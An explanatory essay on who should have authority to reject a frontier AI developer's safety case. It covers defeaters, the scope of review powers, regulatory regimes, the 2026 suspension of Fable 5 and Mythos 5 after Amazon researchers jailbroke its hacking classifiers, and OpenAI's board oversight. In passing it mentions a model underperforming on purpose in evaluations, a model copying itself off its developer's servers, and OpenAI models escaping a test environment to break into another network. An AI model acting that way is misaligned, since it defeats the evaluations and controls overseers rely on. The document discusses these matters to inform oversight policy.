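# Who should have the authority to reject a frontier AI developer's safety case

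## What does it mean to reject a safety case?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in dangerous industries have written them for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Normally the company that built the system writes the case, someone else reviews it, and someone (not always the reviewer) decides whether the system may go into use.

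Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train such models, and two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written safety cases into their safety policies. The authority to tell a developer that its case is not good enough could belong to the company's own board, a public regulator, a licensing authority, or private assessors like those that certify medical devices in Europe. People who argue about who should have this authority often mean different things by "reject".

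### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: an objective (what would count as safe enough), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope (who will use the system and under what safeguards). The argument distinguishes a safety case from a set of test results. To make a safety case, a company that shows it ran every test in its own policy must also explain why passing those tests means that the risk is acceptable.

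Authors usually lay out the reasoning as a tree. The top is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Narrower claims sit below it, and evidence is at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what is known or assumed to the claim in question. Good authors also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

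In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly. So they pick one of the easiest routes to harm, in which the model helps a technical person with no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot do this, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. They then replace the claim that the model cannot do this with a measurable claim about its score on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The evidence is a score no better than an apprentice's.

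Each step down the tree depends on an assumption, and the defeaters are reasons to doubt those assumptions. Commercial pressure might tempt evaluators to choose exercises the model does badly, or they might give up too early on drawing out its best performance. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has. The model might also underperform on purpose. This kind of case is still the easiest to write, because it rests on the model being too weak to do harm. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect developers of stronger models to rely instead on safeguards, then on the model's reliable good behaviour, and eventually on the judgement of trusted AI advisers.

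*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A demonstration of a novice breaking into a power company with the model's help would rebut the claim by showing that it is false. Discovering that the evaluators tested the model without the software tools a real attacker would attach to it would undercut the claim, because the evidence would no longer establish it, though it might still be true. A reviewer who rejects a safety case on undercutting grounds is therefore not saying that the model is dangerous.

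To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

which is near zero for worthless evidence and near one for strong evidence. Suppose a harmless model would fail the hacking exercises 95% of the time, and a dangerous one, lazily tested, would fail them 60% of the time. A failed test then scores 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. If thorough testing cuts the dangerous model's failure rate to 5%, the same result scores 0.9. (The numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real ones in. They want reviewers to ask the question.)

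A reviewer can also find every step of a safety case plausible and still be right to reject it, because small doubts add up. If the claims are independent and the top claim follows strictly from them, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. With twenty claims, 99% confidence in each gives about 82% confidence in the top claim, and 95% gives about 36%.

Every safety case leaves some doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat a case as incomplete until someone has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In older industries, the person who accepts these doubts is called the "risk owner" or duty holder, but no one has yet been assigned that role for frontier AI.

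### Five powers that pass for one

Suppose a reviewer of the cyber case finds that the evaluators gave the model too few attempts at each exercise. The reviewer's powers determine what happens next.

A reviewer who only has the power to see the safety case can learn from it but do nothing more. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim arrangement for regulators, who would receive safety cases and gain practice in reading them, but would have no authority to penalise or restrict anybody. A reviewer who may also criticise in private can write to the company, which may run the tests again or ignore the letter.

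Public objection is stronger, because customers, journalists and legislators hear about it. Greenblatt (2025, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*) wants outside groups with no financial ties to the developer to request further information, comment publicly on the level of risk, and say whether the developer's redactions hide important evidence. The developer may still release the model over these groups' objections.

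A reviewer with the power to delay can prevent a developer from releasing a model immediately. The developer must wait for a fixed period or until the review ends, and a default rule settles what happens if the reviewer runs out of time. A developer facing only a delay therefore knows that the wait will end. If the reviewer has the power to block, the model stays out of use until the reviewer is satisfied, which may never happen. Only the power to block is a veto. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways have this power in some countries, where an operator can't get a licence until the regulator approves its safety case.

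The phrase "independent review" covers all five, so a company can truthfully announce that outside experts reviewed its model even if those experts had only the power to read. A stronger power also does not always include the weaker ones. A board can block a release without publishing its reasons, and an authority with a veto but poor access to the evidence may have little basis for a refusal.

### Ways of saying no

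When reviewers reject a safety case outright, they judge that it does not support the proposed use, and that use may not begin. They may instead accept the case conditionally, which lets the developer go ahead within limits, such as serving only vetted customers or adding extra monitoring. Systems normally enter service with limitations of this sort, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft. Reviewers may also postpone the decision and ask for more evidence.

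Whether such a request stops a launch depends on who bears the burden of proof. A request to repeat tests halts the launch if the reviewer must first accept the case, but not if the developer may launch unless the reviewer shows that the model is dangerous. Safety cases traditionally put the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues, for example, assume that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. The burden matters most when evidence is thin and the developer controls most of it, because the developer may then be unable to show that a model is safe even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden, but doubts that their failure to meet it would lead anyone to take strong action. That is a fair worry about any arrangement in which the reviewer can only object.

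Withdrawal means rejecting a safety case after accepting it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification when new evidence invalidates it, because users discover new ways to make a model misbehave and models may pick up new knowledge while in use. A safety case can be written with this in mind. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and lapses once that allowance is used up. But withdrawal only works if somebody can still switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone may have a copy. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a case for such a release needs more foresight at the start. They also list as a defeater the strong incentives any developer has against withdrawing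 a product from the market.

Each of these answers concerns a particular decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent in which the decision is whether to fund further work. The case supports only the claim that an adequate argument for deployment could be made once the planned controls exist, so accepting it would permit only the spending.

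Outsiders notice public release, but a company can start using a model internally months earlier. Clymer and colleagues count this internal use as deployment, and give the example of a powerful model automating AI research. A safety case for internal use covers fewer, more trusted users and perhaps weaker safeguards. It also has to address different hazards, such as a model copying itself out of the company's servers. A reviewer who can veto only public release has no authority over internal use. Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature focuses too much on the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in other fields build up a safety case from the first design decisions onwards.

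### Why it matters who decides

None of this would matter much if every competent decider drew the line in the same place. A simple rule shows why they will not. Let p be the chance that releasing a model causes serious harm, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit of releasing now. Release is worthwhile when

p × H < B

or, put another way, when p is below B/H.

If, for illustration, B is $2 billion and H is $1,000 billion for society as a whole, the limit on p is 0.2%. If the company gains $1 billion from the release and is worth $100 billion, its limit is 1%, because it can lose no more than it is worth and the rest of the damage falls on other people.

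Now suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.5%. Society expects to lose $5 billion for the sake of $2 billion. The company expects to lose $0.5 billion for the sake of $1 billion. Its directors can read the safety case honestly, accept every number in it, and vote for a release that the public should not want. Anywhere between 0.2% and 1% the two disagree in good faith, and better evidence about p will not settle the matter unless it moves p out of that range. (The gap can run the other way. A company that captured only $0.1 billion of the benefit would have a limit of 0.1%, and would be too cautious.)

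Handing the decision to a public official can push the limit below society's. Suppose that a disaster would end the official's career, while few people would trace a delayed medicine or a lost export to the official. If the official counts all of H but only a tenth of B, the limit falls to 0.02%. The official would then reject a model with a p of 0.1%, even though its expected benefit to society is $2 billion and its expected harm is $1 billion. An official who bore no blame for delay would have a limit of zero and could never approve anything. How closely real officials fit this example depends on the institution, but incentives of this kind make the limit too low rather than too high.

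The rule leaves a lot out. B is the benefit of releasing now, so if the alternative is three more weeks of testing, B is only the value of releasing three weeks earlier, and p should count only the risk that the testing might remove. The rule also works poorly when H is very large. As Feakins and colleagues observe, if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would look infinite and no p above zero would pass. British safety regulation handles this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Somebody must still judge what is disproportionate.

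The safety case doesn't set the acceptable level of risk either. Goemans and colleagues say that this level depends on benefits as well as harms, that setting it is a value judgement, and that their method takes it as an input. The sample figures in the literature are far apart. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a period of deployment, while the sketch in Buhl and colleagues uses one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, and both are only examples, but whoever holds the veto will have to choose a number, explicitly or implicitly.

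### Arguing only one side

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the value of p. In practice, much of the evidence for it comes from the developer's own safety case, and critics have long complained that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to conclude that it is.

The best-known instance is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all fourteen people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that 40% of the risks in the safety case had been left open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and that officials had signed it off during a slide presentation. He called such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people who wrote them argued that the aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe.

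Psychologists call this habit confirmation bias. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, made it a central charge against safety cases. Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, added that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, so review may not remove it. She preferred detailed rules based on past accidents, which would be hard to write for frontier AI because it has so little history. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticisms but call this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Greenblatt expects the effect to be worse in AI companies, because their researchers would be writing under pressure to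 make the company look good, and the company would probably not stop if they failed.

One remedy is to make raising doubts part of writing the safety case. Hawkins has authors stop after each layer of the argument to look for challenges to it, known as defeaters, before an independent reviewer sees the result. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters this way on real systems. This surely helps, but the people looking for flaws are still the ones who want the case to succeed.

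Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, which the decider would read beside the safety case. The two sides would exchange several rounds of replies and hold discussions in person, similar to the advisory committees that the US Food and Drug Administration convenes on new medicines. Public money would ensure that the opposing side works at least as hard as the developer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested something similar in 2020, which they called a "countercase". They noted that a countercase is easier to write than a safety case, since one strong defeater is enough to refute a safety case. They also warned that a wholly separate team may raise objections that miss the point.

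Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The history is right, but it is a weaker objection to Clymer and colleagues' proposal than it seems. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave recommended a new name and a slimmer format for a single document, so that its authors would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues propose a competing document written by a rival team, so the ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's idea does not settle whether to adopt theirs.

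Access is the harder problem, because the developer holds the model, the test records and the staff who know where the weak points are. An opposing team that sees only what the developer hands over can find gaps in the argument (undercutting defeaters), but it will seldom find evidence that a claim is false (rebutting defeaters), because that usually takes experiments on the model itself.

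## Who can stop a frontier model today?

In China, developers must file public-facing models with the authorities before launch. Developers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can release a frontier model without first getting a public body to accept a safety case. Two public bodies can still force a model off the market. The European Commission gained that power in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. The US Commerce Department has no law written for the purpose, but in June 2026 its export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models for eighteen days.

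| Body | What it sees before release | Can it delay a release? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | The model, if the developer offers it | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Whatever its testers learn from voluntary access | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users | Yes, in practice |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety documents that the developer publishes | No | No |
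| European Commission | Documents due by about the day of release | No | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, if the developer offers it | No | No |

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

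The 30 days limit the government's early access and do not oblige the developer to wait. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore have the two weakest of the five powers, seeing the model and criticising it in private, and only if the developer invites them. The test covers only hacking. A full safety case might also have to address biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the order sets up no review of either.

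The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give government testers access to major models before and after release. Those agreements, too, made no provision for telling the public what the testers found.

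The White House finished the framework for these reviews in early August and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish the text. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release so that Congress could draw on it when drafting legislation. Until the text is public, outsiders can't tell what officials do if they find a problem with a model.

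Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate set of pledges, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

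The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The announced commitments also don't give auditors or the government the power to hold back a model if an audit goes badly, so an auditor will have only the powers that the company hiring it writes into the contract.

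### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have put duties on frontier developers into law, but none of the three has given itself a veto.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which is unusual because most rules start at public release. The attorney general can seek fines from a company that breaks its own framework. But no official decides whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could write an undemanding one, follow it, and release any model it chose.

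New York came closer to banning the release of dangerous models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original ban would not have required the state's approval before release, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the state could only have gone to court afterwards. Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, also lets developers release models without the state's consent.

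### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

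The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies what developers should send. A company that signs the code agrees to give the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) its safety framework within five business days of adopting the framework. By the time the model goes on the market, the company also sends a Model Report, which is close to a safety case because it must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. But the company does not need the AI Office to accept the report, or even read it, before releasing the model, and in some circumstances it may send the full version up to fifteen business days late.

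The Commission's strongest powers apply after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and call on the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 of the Act it can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. In the terms of the five powers this is a veto, but the Commission exercises it after release, and probably after lengthy correspondence with the developer.

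The UK's AI Security Institute cannot demand access to a model, or delay or block its release. It is part of a government department, and no statute gives it authority over developers. It tests models with their makers' agreement, can tell a developer privately what it found, and publishes some of its results.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests.

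Anthropic openly said that the model underneath Fable was dangerous, so its argument for releasing Fable rested on the safeguards. The company didn't promise that nobody would ever get past them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a user who slipped past them would usually reach only harmless material. A "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, should take a great deal of effort to find, and monitoring should catch whoever found one.

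According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff tested this argument before the launch by attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

It is less clear whether US officials approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that they had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source close to the company, who said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Both accounts come from the company's side. According to other sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered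 export controls on latest AI models* (2026), the government had told Anthropic to expect the release to be the first test case for the new executive order. But the order was a week old and its framework did not exist yet, so nobody had decided what would count as passing.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only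 Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An administration official said the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

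Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut everybody out, although Lutnick had not ordered a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter also restricted use inside Anthropic, which state laws and voluntary testing cannot do.

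### The government's reasons

Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported that his reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Both descriptions can be right, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving his evidence for it.

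David Sacks, an adviser to the president, made the fuller public case on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic especially should see it that way because it had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) includes the opening of his post, in which he presents all this as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. His account is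 therefore second-hand, though he is close to the people who made the decision.

Anthropic's attitude seems to have mattered as much as the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt it could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable down, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

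Trust was already low. Some weeks earlier the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, said that suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos partly motivated the June order. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

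Other companies' models can also be jailbroken, but only Anthropic received a letter. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own defences. This is a coherent reason to treat a strong model more severely than a weak one with the same flaw, but it also requires prior approval, which the president's order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

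Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter does not need the sign-off that an export licence does (S&P Global, 2026).

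Some suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Sacks denied any connection. The public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. The officials who made the decision published no analysis of the model, which makes the suspicion hard for them to rebut.

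### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but said the government was wrong. Its 12 June statement described the jailbreak as narrow, saying it essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar holes. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

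Many security specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit.

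Amazon had refuted the claim that Fable's classifiers would stop this sort of request. Anthropic was relying on a broader claim, that Fable gives attackers no dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, and its comparison supports that claim for the flaws in Amazon's report. But those flaws were simple, and a prompt that gets past the classifiers on a simple flaw might also get past them on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model could find. Officials feared this, and Fox Business reported that the workaround had opened the advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the workaround exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The comparison it published does not describe a trial on harder targets, and the government offered no public evidence.

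This dispute stemmed from a disagreement over the burden of proof. Sacks considered a gap in the safeguards around a cyberweapon serious until Anthropic closed it. Anthropic wanted evidence of a harmful result before anyone recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### The models return

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could supply the model without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and could let its own foreign staff use it again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

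The version with fewer safeguards came back first, and it was accepted on a condition about its users rather than the software. This makes sense if the main worry was who might get hold of the model, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. His letter tied the decision to three commitments by Anthropic, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026): to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

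Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often, passing them to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If the two sides had shared such a scale on 12 June, they would at least have known what they disagreed about.

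It remains unclear which of these steps persuaded the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had explained what changes or assurances had led to the decision. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the old safeguards were not obviously the problem. The risk could still have been unacceptable, since a foreign intelligence service may try harder than any tester, but Commerce did not publish an explanation of how it could be unacceptable despite such strong safeguards. In announcing the withdrawal, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law had required the company to obtain that approval.

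### Requests that companies dare not refuse

The episode soon affected other developers. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. The request was formally voluntary, but at the July hearing Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

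In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It worries that an administration could abuse secret rules, for example by giving its own party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the opposition, without anyone knowing.

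The executive order's rejection of mandatory licensing covers only the section on voluntary testing, and a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched. The order therefore did not guarantee developers protection from compulsion. The think tank's further claim of a "stark contradiction" between the order and the June directive overstates what the order promised.

Five Democratic senators pressed the administration on 4 August over how it had acted on Fable, in a letter that Sen. Warner's office published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They objected to the undisclosed standards, the lack of notice, and a settlement that the government negotiated out of public view. They did not argue that the government should have left Fable alone. They acknowledged that it may have been responding to real security concerns,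 and they cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network.

The senators warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The worry is reasonable, but the share price is thin evidence for it because it reflects what investors expected rather than what customers did. The senators asked the administration to name the officials who make these decisions and to explain what notice a company would get and how it could present technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, the question it had argued over with Anthropic during those eighteen days.

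## Can a company's own board refuse its safety case?

On paper, a company's own board can refuse its safety case. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, Google DeepMind withholds its most capable models from general release until an internal body approves the safety case, and Anthropic's board must approve some of the company's risk reports. The public record of boards using these powers contains only two formal requests for delay, both at OpenAI, and no outright refusals.

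A company's employees typically read the evidence before its directors do. Some employees write the safety case, others review it, and an executive usually decides whether to accept it. The company's ability to refuse its own safety case therefore depends on who appoints the reviewers and what happens when an executive disagrees with them.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, splits the work of a safety case between two internal reports. Employees test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. The group judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" capability threshold, or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed either threshold, a Safeguards Report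 must explain how it could cause severe harm, what prevents each kind of harm, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains.

The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk, much as a duty holder does in older industries. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. He or she may act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in 2025 that the framework did not name the members.

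The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the executives and may review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision, but a launch goes ahead unless the directors step in, so they have to hear about a problem in time. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases, and employees may request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. It doesn't promise to announce when the chief executive has overruled the group, and it doesn't publish a launch report for a model it never releases.

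OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California and EU law. California can fine the company for violating this one. But the framework gives little detail on who decides whether to launch a model, and refers readers to the older policy for details.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for allowing the change.

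Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. On safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A board that followed this rule would apply society's limit on acceptable risk even when the company would gain from exceeding it.

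These terms don't fit well with the 2025 framework. A launch should wait for the committee's consent if the committee has a right of approval, but it goes ahead until somebody objects if the board can only reverse decisions. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell what happens when the committee says nothing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, adds that OpenAI has never said which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

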